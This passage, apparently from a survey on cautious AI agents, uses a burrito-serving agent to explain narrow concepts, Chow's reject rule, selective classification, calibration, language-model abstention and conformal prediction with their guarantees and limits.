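The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that designers needed to work on narrow concepts. In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, the designers hope that the system will apply the word "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which he thought hopeless. In the second, a burrito is whatever a certain judge would accept given enough time, and the judge is a process that people can actually run. The system then earns rewards by making things the judge accepts. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, the system can learn it and use it to earn high rewards, so nobody has to build in the narrow concept.

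Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system could not take over and that would catch any unknown poison. It seemed to him much simpler to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define an ideal standard for burritos, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power.

Christiano replied that the plan looked feasible if the judge had to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. A judge that checks 1% of burritos can use 50 times as much computation on each as the maker did, and this increases the total computation by only half. He thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough. He accepted that simply asking the judge to evaluate the burrito would not work, and called finding a better strategy the biggest open problem for his approach.

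The two proposals protect against different mistakes. Suppose the judge can't detect iodine-131. A system trained on the judge's verdicts earns the same reward with or without the iodine, so training doesn't teach it to leave the iodine out. A narrow rule could still exclude it if the system's description of a burrito includes what the burrito is made of. On the other hand, a judge can rate the strange things the system produces during training, while five sample burritos provide no feedback on them.

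Christiano's argument also depends on a reward that penalizes mistakes heavily. If a good burrito earns 1 point, a poisoned one loses 1, and making nothing scores 0, then a burrito that is 90% likely to be safe earns 0.8 points on average. The system would learn to serve it, even though it is not definitely safe.

### How the choice of features changes the region

Which region is narrowest depends on how the designer describes the cases. The smallest rectangle around the five pickled fillings also includes a filling with 1 g of salt and 1 g of vinegar. But in all five examples the two amounts add up to 6 g. Perhaps salt and vinegar can replace each other as preservatives, so only the total matters. In that case, the filling with 1 g of each would spoil.

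Suppose the designer had recorded the total and the difference instead, which give the same information because the salt and vinegar can be calculated from them. The smallest rectangle now requires a total of exactly 6 g and a difference of at most 4 g either way. It excludes both the dangerous filling and the one with 5 g of each, which the first rectangle included. Each region is the smallest rectangle consistent with the same five fillings under its own description. Only one description makes the true rule a rectangle, and the theorem's guarantee applies only to that one.

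Recording more features makes it more likely that one of them will reveal a poison, but it also shrinks the region. If five burritos are a random sample, a sixth from the same source falls between their lowest and highest values on any one continuous feature with probability 2/3. If ten such features vary independently, it falls within the range on all ten less than 2% of the time. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses 20 sample burritos in its example, which raises the figure for ten features to about 37%. An agent that makes its own burritos can aim for the middle of the range only on features it can control. If cooks made all the samples on a Tuesday and the agent records the day, it can serve burritos only on Tuesdays.

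Taylor and colleagues consider letting a program find the important features by compressing the descriptions of the examples. The system would then make objects that match the examples on those features alone. They warn that some strange object might count as a good match under this compression.

A similar choice arises when two rules fit the examples and neither lies inside the other. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) studies a learner that sees only positive examples of an unknown infinite set and must produce new members. The learner works down a list of candidate rules, keeping each rule that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier rule that fits them. It then uses the last rule it kept. If the list runs from simple rules to complicated ones, this is close to looking for a rule that is both simple and narrow.

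Suppose the examples are again 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the list is "whole numbers", "odd numbers", "odd primes" and "whole numbers ending in 3, 5 or 9". The learner keeps the first three rules and drops the fourth, which includes 9 and so does not lie inside the odd primes. The smallest new number it can produce is 7. If the last two rules are swapped, the learner keeps the rule about endings and drops the primes, and the smallest new number it can produce is 9. Only the order of the rules has changed, but each order leads to a number that the last rule kept under the other order excludes.

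Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, whatever order the examples come in, this learner eventually produces only true members of the set. But it cannot detect when it has reached that point, so an agent using it might serve several bad burritos first. When the list of possible rules is finite, they use a safer method, which produces a new item only if every rule that fits the examples includes it. After a certain number of different examples, which depends only on the list, this method never runs out of new members to produce.

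Taylor and colleagues doubt whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, that is, whether the rules people would call suitably cautious have anything else in common. The pickled fillings and the reordered list support that doubt, because in both examples the result depends on a choice that the data do not settle. A narrow rule still spares the designer from listing every poison, but she has to find a description of burritos that any poison would alter. One such feature might be "contains a substance found in none of the samples". It would exclude botulinum toxin, ricin and iodine-131, but also a new spice.

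## Confidence thresholds and the option to reject

An agent that follows a narrow rule rejects every filling that contains a new spice, even if the spice is almost certainly harmless. An agent that can estimate how likely a filling is to be edible can instead compare the risk of serving it with the downside of holding back, and serve it when the risk is small enough.

### Chow's rule

Suppose serving a bad burrito has a loss of 100, abstaining has a loss of 1, and serving a good burrito has no loss. If a filling is edible with probability *p*, the expected loss from serving it is 100(1 − *p*). The agent should serve it if that is less than 1, so when *p* is above 0.99. In general, if a wrong act has loss *w* and abstaining has loss *a*, the threshold is 1 − *a*/*w*. If abstaining had a loss of 20 because customers would go hungry, the threshold would fall to 0.8.

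This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. A program that sorts cases needs a second threshold for answering "no". If both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 100, the two-label version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) has the program answer "yes" above 0.99 and "no" below 0.01, and abstain in between.

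*Decision-theoretic rough sets* reach the same threshold. They are probabilistic rough sets whose thresholds come from costs. The formula that Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, give for the upper threshold *α* lets the cost of deferring depend on whether the case is good or bad:

*α* = (*A* − *D*₀) / ((*A* − *D*₀) + (*D*₁ − *G*))

Here *A* is the cost of accepting a bad case, *G* is the cost of accepting a good one, and *D*₀ and *D*₁ are the costs of deferring on a bad and a good case. If *A* = 100, *D*₀ = *D*₁ = 1 and *G* = 0, then *α* = 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99. In a loan example from the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026), a default costs the bank 100, and a manual review costs 10 for an applicant who would default and 5 for one who would repay. The bank should then approve applicants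 whose probability of repaying is at least 90/95, or about 0.947.

Pawlak's lower approximation corresponds to an *α* of 1. With finite losses, the formula gives that value only if *D*₁ equals *G*, so Pawlak's rule suits an agent that loses nothing by deferring on a good dish instead of serving it.

At the other extreme, a threshold derived from costs may have little to do with being sure. Liu and colleagues apply the formula to oil exploration and find that investing is justified when the probability of oil is above about 38% for one type of oilfield and about 65% for another. The "positive region" then contains the sites where investing is worth the risk.

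### Risk against action rate

*Selective classification* is the study of classifiers that may abstain. Its main measure is *selective risk*, the error rate among the cases on which the agent acts. Lowering the confidence threshold raises the action rate and usually the selective risk. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 fillings a confidence score, and a laboratory then tests them all. Each row below shows what happens if the agent serves every filling that scores at or above that row's threshold.

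| Confidence | Fillings | Inedible | Action rate | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 900 |
| 0.97 | 200 | 6 | 40% | 1.75% | 1,300 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 60% | 4.5% | 3,100 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 60 | 80% | 10.9% | 8,900 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 120 | 100% | 20.7% | 20,700 |

The total cost uses the same figures of 100 and 1. Serving nothing would cost 1,000. Serving only the first group has the lowest total cost, and a threshold of 0.99 results in that policy.

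Designers who can't assign a loss to abstaining can instead limit selective risk and maximize the action rate, or set a minimum action rate and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both formulations lead to the same kind of rule as assigning a loss does: act on cases whose individual risk is below some threshold. The rules differ only in the threshold and in what the agent does with cases exactly on it.

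A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all the fillings served, so very safe fillings can offset ones that are riskier than the limit. Suppose the designer allows 2%. The first two groups together have a risk of 1.75%, so the agent may serve the second group although 3% of it is bad. To use up the remaining allowance, the optimal rule also serves 12 or 13 fillings picked at random from the third group, where one in ten is bad.

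### A bound from a finite sample

The laboratory found one bad filling among the 200 in the first group, but the true rate could be higher than 0.5%. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking the written reasoning of language models, puts an upper bound on the true rate, of a type that Geifman and El-Yaniv used in 2017. Suppose *n* labelled cases score above a fixed threshold and *e* of them are errors. If the true selective risk is *r*, *e* has a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *r*. Let *r*⁺ be the value of *r* at which *e* or fewer errors would occur with probability *δ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true selective risk is no higher than *r*⁺.

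For one error in 200 and *δ* = 0.05, *r*⁺ is about 2.35%. To bring it down to 1% with one error, the designer would need 473 fillings above the threshold. At an action rate of 20%, that means testing about 2,400 fillings in all.

The bound doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be right, because it only counts errors. It does have three other requirements:

1. The labelled cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution.
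2. The labels are correct.
3. Nobody used these labelled cases to train the model or to choose the threshold.

To compare all five thresholds in the table on the same data, a designer can replace *δ* with *δ*/5, which raises the limit for the first group to about 3.3%.

To rule out the useless agent that never acts, *Certify or Refuse* (2026) defines its selective risk as infinite.

### Calibration and ranking

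Counting errors afterwards can show that a threshold works badly, but the agent still needs good probabilities to choose its cases well. These only need to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too strict when it objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and that this is impossible in practice. However, a threshold of 0.99 leaves little room for error. If the agent assigns 0.995 to fillings that are edible only 95% of the time, each one it serves has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for abstaining.

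A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the fillings it labels edible with 0.9 confidence should be edible. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and a calibrated model can still fail in two ways.

First, a calibrated model may not distinguish between cases. In the table, 79.3% of all fillings are edible. A model that assigned 0.793 to every filling would be perfectly calibrated, but an agent using it with a threshold of 0.99 would never serve anything.

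Second, a score can be calibrated overall but unreliable for a subgroup, such as patients with a rare condition for whom a generally reliable test is nearly always wrong. *Multicalibration* requires confidence to be right within many subgroups as well as overall, but someone has to specify the subgroups.

Engineers often calibrate a model after training by adjusting its scores. If the adjustment doesn't change the order of the cases, the agent accepts the same cases as before at any given action rate and makes the same errors. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that this changes the order only in rare cases. With just two labels, it can't change the order at all. Calibration still matters for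 Chow's rule, which compares the score itself with the threshold, because it can help the agent stop in the right place on its list of cases.

### What limits selective classifiers

Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. A perfect ranking of the 1,000 fillings would put the 793 edible ones first. An agent serving 80% of the fillings would then have a selective risk of 0.9%, compared with 10.9% in the table. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to five sources: chance in the outcomes, a model too simple for the task, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

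Several scoring methods were tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling made the models better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the cases.

They also trained a second network to predict the first one's mistakes. If its predictions are better than those based on the first network's own confidence, the confidence ranking can be improved. On CIFAR-100, this test showed a good deal of room for improvement with ordinary confidence scores and almost none with the five-network average.

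A smaller experiment used two versions of Google's Gemma 3 language model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Averaged over all action rates, the gap was 10.7 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 8.2 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The gap varied far more with the kind of question than with the size of the model. For the smaller model, it was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter.

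### High confidence far from the training data

Most of these measurements use test cases that resemble the training cases. Far from the training data, a model can be highly confident without good reason. Suppose an agent has learned that fillings with 3 g of vinegar per portion keep well and those with 1 g spoil. It computes a score of 4(*v* − 2) for *v* grams of vinegar and converts it to a probability that the filling will keep well, using the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score). A filling with 3 g gets a probability of 0.982, and an inedible one with 30 g gets almost exactly 1. The score measures how far a case lies from the dividing line, and the agent treats that distance as evidence even where it has no examples. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, so their scores can also keep growing far from the data.

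Less extreme changes also make confidence less reliable. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and on cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the corruption grew stronger, the classifiers fell further below the perfect ranking, and confidence no longer picked out the easy cases. In 2019, Snoek and colleagues had reported a similar decline in the quality of many uncertainty measures.

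How well a designer can correct a policy after the mixture of cases changes depends on the kind of change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) includes experiments on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which are outside its scope. When the share of these out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of a policy set on the old mixture fell to 75.3%, so about a quarter of the requests it accepted were errors. Giving each kind of labelled case the correct weight for the new mixture raised precision to 93.5%, with the policy acting on 45.5% of requests. According to *Certify or Refuse*, a guarantee based on reweighting requires a limit on how much more common any kind of case can become. Reweighting can't cover a kind that was missing from the labelled cases.

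A change in the answers is harder to handle. For instance, the beans may look the same as before but spoil more often because the supplier has changed its process. Reweighting can't help because the mix of descriptions is the same. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating with fresh labels after a 5% change of this kind restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the action rate. After a 10% change, the recalibrated policy abstained on everything. Even with 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

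### Whether language models decline to answer

Language models can abstain simply by saying that they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 data sets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

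The models may have had some of the information they needed to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. If the same is true of these models, the fault lies partly in how they decide whether to answer.

Ordinary training encourages language models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives abstention a reward *c* between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q* earns *q* on average, so the model should attempt a problem only if *q* is above *c*. This is Chow's rule again, and the burrito example corresponds to a *c* of 0.99.

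Standard training methods often failed with this reward. With *c* at 0.4, a small model learned to abstain on every training problem. Once a model almost always abstains, the training signal that could make it try something else nearly vanishes. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error))

The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, which keeps pushing the model to make attempts. The result differs slightly from Chow's rule. If attempts at a problem succeed with a probability *q* below *c*, this quantity is highest when the model still makes an attempt with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*). If *c* is 0.99 and a filling has an even chance of being bad, the burrito agent would serve it 2% of the time.

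They trained one 4-billion-parameter model with five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, and tested it on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Moving from the least cautious setting to the most cautious, with *c* at 0.8, reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the selective risk, the share of the model's answers that were wrong, was still at least a third at the most cautious setting, because the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the least cautious setting and so at most 17.8% at the most cautious.

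The model's caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a more cautious model even solved more puzzles. Trained with *c* at 0.5, it completed 77.4% of puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model trained only to win completed 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safe moves led to positions that were easier to finish.

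### How a high-confidence region differs from the others

The certain region of an agent that acts above a confidence threshold differs in kind from the regions that rough sets and unanimous agreement produce.

| | Lower approximation | Unanimous agreement | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case is in the region if | every labelled case with the same description falls under the concept | every hypothesis that fits the examples includes it | its estimated probability is above the threshold |
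| Guarantee | no false positives among the labelled cases | no false positives among any cases | none from the score alone; a limit on the average error rate after testing |
| Main assumption | every case in the table has a correct label | the true concept is among the hypotheses, and the labels are correct | future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases |
| An unfamiliar case | matches no block, so it stays out | is in only if all the hypotheses include it | can get any score, including the highest |

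Agreement among all the hypotheses does not always exclude unfamiliar cases. If every hypothesis had the form "edible with at least *v* grams of vinegar", they would all classify the filling with 30 g as edible. The true rule would then be missing from the set, and a designer could see this by reading the list of hypotheses, but a network's confidence score comes with no such list.

In *Three-way Learnability*, Campagner and Ciucci study learners that choose from a set of rules, each of which may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". They need to assume only that some rule in the set makes no errors, which is trivially true if the set includes the rule that always answers "unsure". With enough examples, the learner's error rate is probably below a chosen *ε*. To get an error rate of exactly zero, they go back to assuming realizability and have the learner abstain wherever the remaining hypotheses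 disagree.

The two approaches are easiest to compare when the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis. The ten burritos left seven possible limits, from 2 to 8 hours. If all seven are equally likely, a tub at 3 hours is edible with probability 6/7 (about 0.86). With a threshold of 0.99, the agent abstains on it, as it would if it required complete agreement. But if experience with other foods leads the agent to give the 2-hour limit a probability of 0.005, the probability that the tub is edible rises to 0.995 and the agent serves it.

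That 0.5% is the chance that the limit is 2 hours, in which case every tub at 3 hours is bad. If the limit is higher, none is, so the figure doesn't mean that one tub in 200 is bad. Suppose 1,000 such tubs arrive one after another and nobody reports back. Under Chow's rule, applied to each tub separately, the agent serves them all, because the expected cost of 0.5 per tub is less than the cost of abstaining. The total expected cost is 500. Asking about the first tub would cost 1 and show whether the other 999 are bad. The total expected cost would then be about 6, including the small chance that the agent has to hold back all the rest.

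## Conformal prediction: sets with a guaranteed error rate

If an agent acts only above a confidence threshold, its error rate has no known limit until someone tests that threshold on labelled cases. In *conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer presented in a 2005 book, the designer chooses an error rate first and then uses labelled cases to set the threshold. The method works with any model, however badly calibrated, and does not assume that the true concept is among the learner's hypotheses.

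Conformal prediction outputs a *prediction set*, which contains every label it can't rule out at the chosen error rate. If the question is whether a filling is edible, the set can be {yes}, {no}, {yes, no} or, occasionally, empty.

### How 99 labelled fillings determine the cutoff

The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, needs some labelled cases that nobody used to train the model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the general recipe. With 99 labelled fillings and a target of 95%, it has four steps:

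1. The designer computes a *nonconformity score* for each filling, which measures how badly its true label fits the model's prediction. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. She sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. For *n* scores and an error level *α*, she takes as her cutoff the score in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.95 × 100, so the cutoff is the 95th smallest score.
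4. For a new filling, she computes the score that each possible label would have, and puts every label at or below the cutoff into the set.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. A label then enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3. A filling with a 90% predicted probability of being edible gets {yes}, one at 60% gets {yes, no}, and one at 20% gets {no}.

*Coverage* is the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. To prove that it is 95% here, we only need to assume *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 99 old fillings and the new one is equally likely. For simplicity, we also assume that no two scores are equal.

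1. Imagine adding the new filling's score, computed with its true label, to the other 99. The agent doesn't know this score, but it exists.
2. Because the fillings are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th.
3. The true label is in the set if the new score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the other 99. This happens exactly when its rank among all 100 is 95th or lower.
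4. The probability of that is 95/100.

This argument holds regardless of the model's quality. A poor model also achieves 95% coverage, but it outputs the set {yes, no} more often.

The 95% is an average over draws of both the 99 old fillings and the new one, but a designer usually calibrates once and keeps her cutoff. If many designers each drew 99 fillings, about one in twenty would get a cutoff with true coverage below 91%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation, and a designer can also aim for slightly more coverage than she needs.

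### Where the errors fall

An agent that acts only on sure cases serves a filling only when the filling's prediction set is exactly {yes}. Those fillings are its certain region, and the ones with {yes, no} are in the boundary. Serving only the fillings in the certain region does not guarantee that at most 5% of those served are bad.

Suppose 1,000 new fillings arrive, and the method gives 600 of them the set {yes, no} and the other 400 a single label. With 95% coverage, we expect 50 sets to miss the true label. A set with both labels can't miss, so all 50 misses fall among the 400 single-label sets, where the error rate is 12.5%.

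The agent serves only the {yes} fillings, and their error rate can be even higher. If 100 of the 400 sets are {yes} and all the misses are among them, half of the fillings it serves are bad. In general, coverage limits the error rate in the certain region only to *α* divided by the region's share of all cases. If the region contains 5% of cases or fewer, this limit is 100% or more and guarantees nothing.

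Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found this problem in real data on drug discovery. The task was to find molecules active against an HIV target, and only 3% were. With coverage set at 90%, about 80% of the molecules whose set was {active} were inactive. About a tenth of the sets were {active}, so about 70% of those would have been wrong even if they had included every active molecule.

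Raising coverage to 99% still left more than 35% of the single-label sets wrong. Higher coverage allows fewer misses, but it also produces fewer single-label sets, so the share of those sets that are wrong can stay high.

### Three repairs

One fix is to calibrate each label separately. When the designer decides whether to leave "no" out of a new filling's set, she compares that filling only with the inedible fillings in the calibration data. If she has 99 of those, she leaves "no" out for at most 5% of inedible fillings, on average, so at most 5% of them enter the certain region. This is a form of *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which calibrates within categories.

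The guarantee limits the share of bad fillings that the agent accepts, but a large share of what it accepts can still be bad. If 900 of 1,000 fillings are bad, a 5% limit means the agent may accept 45 of them. If it also accepts 55 of the 100 good ones, 45% of what it accepts is bad. The guarantee still holds if bad fillings become more common, provided they look the same as before.

Jin and Candès limit the share of the region that is bad. Their method handles new cases in batches and gives each one a *conformal p-value*, which is small when there is strong evidence that the case is good. With one of their recommended scores, the p-value of a new filling is

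(1 + the number of inedible calibration fillings that the model rated higher) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* counts all the calibration fillings, edible and inedible. The designer chooses a target *q* for the share of bad fillings. For a batch of *m*, the method finds the largest number *k* such that at least *k* fillings have p-values of *qk*/*m* or less, and selects those fillings.

Suppose there are 999 calibration fillings and a batch of 100 new ones, and *q* is 10%. If the model rated at most 30 inedible calibration fillings above each of 40 fillings in the batch, those 40 have p-values of at most 0.031. The limit for *k* = 40 is 0.04, so the agent may serve all 40. This works because if about 3% of fillings are bad but rated this highly, a batch of 100 should contain about three of them, and three out of 40 is less than 10%.

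Jin and Candès prove that the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad cases among those selected, is at most *q*. The actual rate on the HIV data was very close to the target.

Limiting the false discovery rate comes closest to what premise 1 requires, since it concerns the cases on which the agent acts. But a batch from which the agent selects nothing counts as having no errors. If the agent serves food from only one batch in ten, all the food it serves could be bad and the rate would still not exceed 10%.

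The difference is largest when cases arrive one at a time, because each batch then contains a single case and the method limits only the probability that a case is both selected and bad. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a guarantee of this kind to decide whom to treat, for example with a drug. They require that a new person has at most a probability *α* of both receiving the treatment and doing worse because of it. They point out that treating people at random with probability *α* would satisfy this requirement. If a treatment harms 40% of people and *α* is 5%, treating a random 5% would harm only 2% of the population, which is well within the limit, but 40% of those treated. Their own method does much better than random treatment by looking for people whom the treatment is unlikely to harm, but the guarantee alone does not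 require this.

The third repair makes coverage hold for the selected cases. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, start from any selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration data. For each selected case, they keep only the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected in that case's place, and compute a new cutoff from them. Given that the rule has selected a case, the new set contains the true label with probability at least 95%.

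In the example with 1,000 fillings, the designer could apply this to the 400 with a single label. The expected number of misses among them would fall from 50 to at most 20. However, some of the new sets would contain both labels. If 200 did, all 20 misses could fall among the other 200, for an error rate of 10%. An agent that acts only on the fillings still marked {yes} has made a second selection, which the guarantee does not cover.

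Jin and Ren warn about this kind of reasoning in medicine. In one proposal for diagnosis, a person steps in when the prediction set is too large. This in effect approves the small sets, and more than 5% of those may miss the disease.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) presents a related method that limits the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the true label. Jin and Ren note that ordinary conformal prediction already meets this limit when there is only one new case, because a case that the rule does not select counts as no error.

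### Why there is no guarantee for each case

All these guarantees are averages over some group of cases, but people sometimes read them as statements about an individual case. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe conformal prediction as "personalized", which would mislead the patient with the rare condition.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 95% for every possible description of a case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the distribution. When features vary continuously, any method that guaranteed it for every distribution would have to give trivial sets, a result that *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits to Vovk and colleagues.

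This is roughly why. Suppose a filling has exactly 3.1416 g of vinegar. The calibration data almost certainly contain no filling with exactly that amount, and they can't rule out that fillings very close to it could behave quite differently from the rest. A method that makes no assumptions has to allow for this, so it can't exclude either label.

Agreement among all hypotheses avoids this problem because realizability excludes most of the strange distributions that a method without assumptions has to allow for.

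Barber and colleagues therefore look for weaker but still useful goals. One is to guarantee coverage within groups that the designer names in advance. If the canteen describes dishes only by filling and storage place, it can calibrate separately on refrigerated beans and refrigerated chicken. Like multicalibration, this helps the patient only if somebody has named her condition as a group, and each additional group needs its own data.

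### Rare catastrophes

Conformal prediction also can't certify an error rate that is too low for the amount of data. Suppose the designer with 99 labelled fillings wants an error level of 0.5%. Under the formula, the cutoff should be the 100th smallest score, but there are only 99, so the procedure sets the cutoff to infinity. Every set then becomes {yes, no}, and the agent never serves anything.

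This happens whenever *α* is below 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 old fillings, the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring worse than all of them, and the old scores contain no information about how much worse it might be. To certify an error rate of one in a million, the designer needs at least 999,999 labelled fillings.

Calibrating by class makes the shortage more obvious. To ensure that at most 5% of jars with botulism toxin get into the certain region, the designer needs at least 19 jars with the toxin. If one jar in 10,000 contains it, she would have to test about 190,000 jars to find them. She could contaminate jars in a laboratory instead, but then she would have to assume that these resemble the jars that go bad by themselves.

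The p-values of Jin and Candès have the same limit, since none can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). With 999 calibration fillings, a batch of 100 and a target of one bad filling per 1,000 served, the agent may serve either the whole batch or nothing, and it may serve the batch only if the model rated every filling in it above every inedible calibration filling.

Ensuring that a batch probably contains no errors is harder still. The simplest way is to divide the permitted probability of any error by the number of cases, and use the result as the error level for each case. Allowing a 10% chance of any error in a batch of 1,000 gives an error level of 1 in 10,000 per case, which requires a calibration set of at least 9,999 cases.

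### An objection from 2016

Taylor and colleagues considered conformal prediction as a way to detect when examples leave a concept ambiguous. They accepted that it would often detect ambiguous cases, because a method that gave such cases a single label would be wrong too often. But they objected that it assumes exchangeability, which is only slightly weaker than assuming that all cases are independent draws from one distribution, and that being right 95% of the time is not enough when a single error could be highly undesirable.

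The second objection is partly out of date. A designer can choose a level other than 95%, and later repairs let her limit errors among the cases the agent acts on. With enough labels, she can make that limit quite low. That may be enough for a canteen that wants few stale burritos.

Conformal prediction doesn't meet Taylor and colleagues' standard of zero significant mistakes, because a fixed error rate allows more errors the longer the agent works. At one bad filling per 1,000, an agent that serves a million fillings can be expected to serve up to 1,000 bad ones. If one of those errors would be catastrophic, the repairs are insufficient, and certifying a much lower rate soon requires an impractical number of labels.

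The first objection still stands, because the p-values and the recalculated cutoffs both depend on exchangeability, which an agent's own actions can break. Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of method for data that change. One reweights the calibration cases, which requires some knowledge of how the data have changed. The other adjusts the cutoff in response to recent misses. This can bring the long-run error rate back to its target, but the agent has to make mistakes before the method can correct the cutoff.

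The KWIK framework, which Taylor and colleagues preferred, needs realizability instead of exchangeability, so a designer has to decide which assumption she can better defend. Conformal prediction is the better choice if her cases come from a stable source and she doesn't know what form the true rule takes.

### Error rates, costs and the worst case

A three-way decision starts from the losses caused by errors and delays, while conformal prediction starts from an error rate. *Three-way decision and conformal prediction* (Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) shows how to convert each into the other and when the conversion changes nothing. Campagner's thesis, *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*, reprints the paper, including the proofs.

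The result is simplest when all errors carry the same penalty. Suppose again that the penalty is 100 for an error and 1 for abstaining. The designer turns a three-way classifier into a conformal predictor, then turns that back into a three-way classifier. If the original classifier made errors on at most 1% of the labelled cases, its "yes" and "no" answers stay the same. If it made more errors, the new version abstains instead.

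The conversion is thus a check on the classifier's probabilities, which may be wrong. But the 1% limit on errors applies to all labelled cases, including those on which the classifier abstained, so a classifier that answers for only a tenth of the cases could be wrong in 10% of those answers and still pass. With accurate probabilities, Chow's rule would accept only cases that each have at most a 1% risk of error.

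Experiments compared these methods on 12 data sets, using two common types of classifier. Each method was scored by its total penalty, with a smaller penalty for a set of several labels than for a wrong answer. The three-way classifiers, with or without the conversion, did better than classifiers that always gave a single answer. Cautious classifiers built directly from conformal prediction did not differ significantly from the single-answer classifiers.

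Campagner and Ciucci also connect three-way decisions with selective classification. They define one three-way classifier for every possible version space, and El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error result follows as a special case when a learner chooses among these classifiers. In their more general theorem, halving the permitted error rate roughly doubles the number of examples the bound requires, but halving the permitted unnecessary abstention roughly quadruples it.

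A prediction set also contains less information than a probability. With the cutoff of 0.7, a filling that is 69% likely to be edible and one that is 31% likely both get {yes, no}. Hullman and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear how people should use the sets. A doctor who sees {psoriasis, melanoma} does not learn which is more likely. With calibrated probabilities, she could weigh the risk of missing a melanoma against the cost of a test.

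Kiyani and colleagues showed in 2025 that prediction sets are optimal for a decision maker who wants the best possible worst case. The burrito agent decides this way when it serves a filling only if its set is {yes}. If the set is {yes, no}, serving could lose 100, while abstaining loses only 1. If the set is {yes}, serving loses nothing as long as the true label is in the set.

This rule makes sense for an agent whose designer distrusts the model's probabilities. If the probabilities are good, the rule throws away useful information. An agent that loses a lot by abstaining might reasonably serve the filling at 69% and hold back the one at 31%, but it can't use their prediction sets to tell them apart.

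### Robots that ask when the set has several options

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, especially since the metal one could start a fire.

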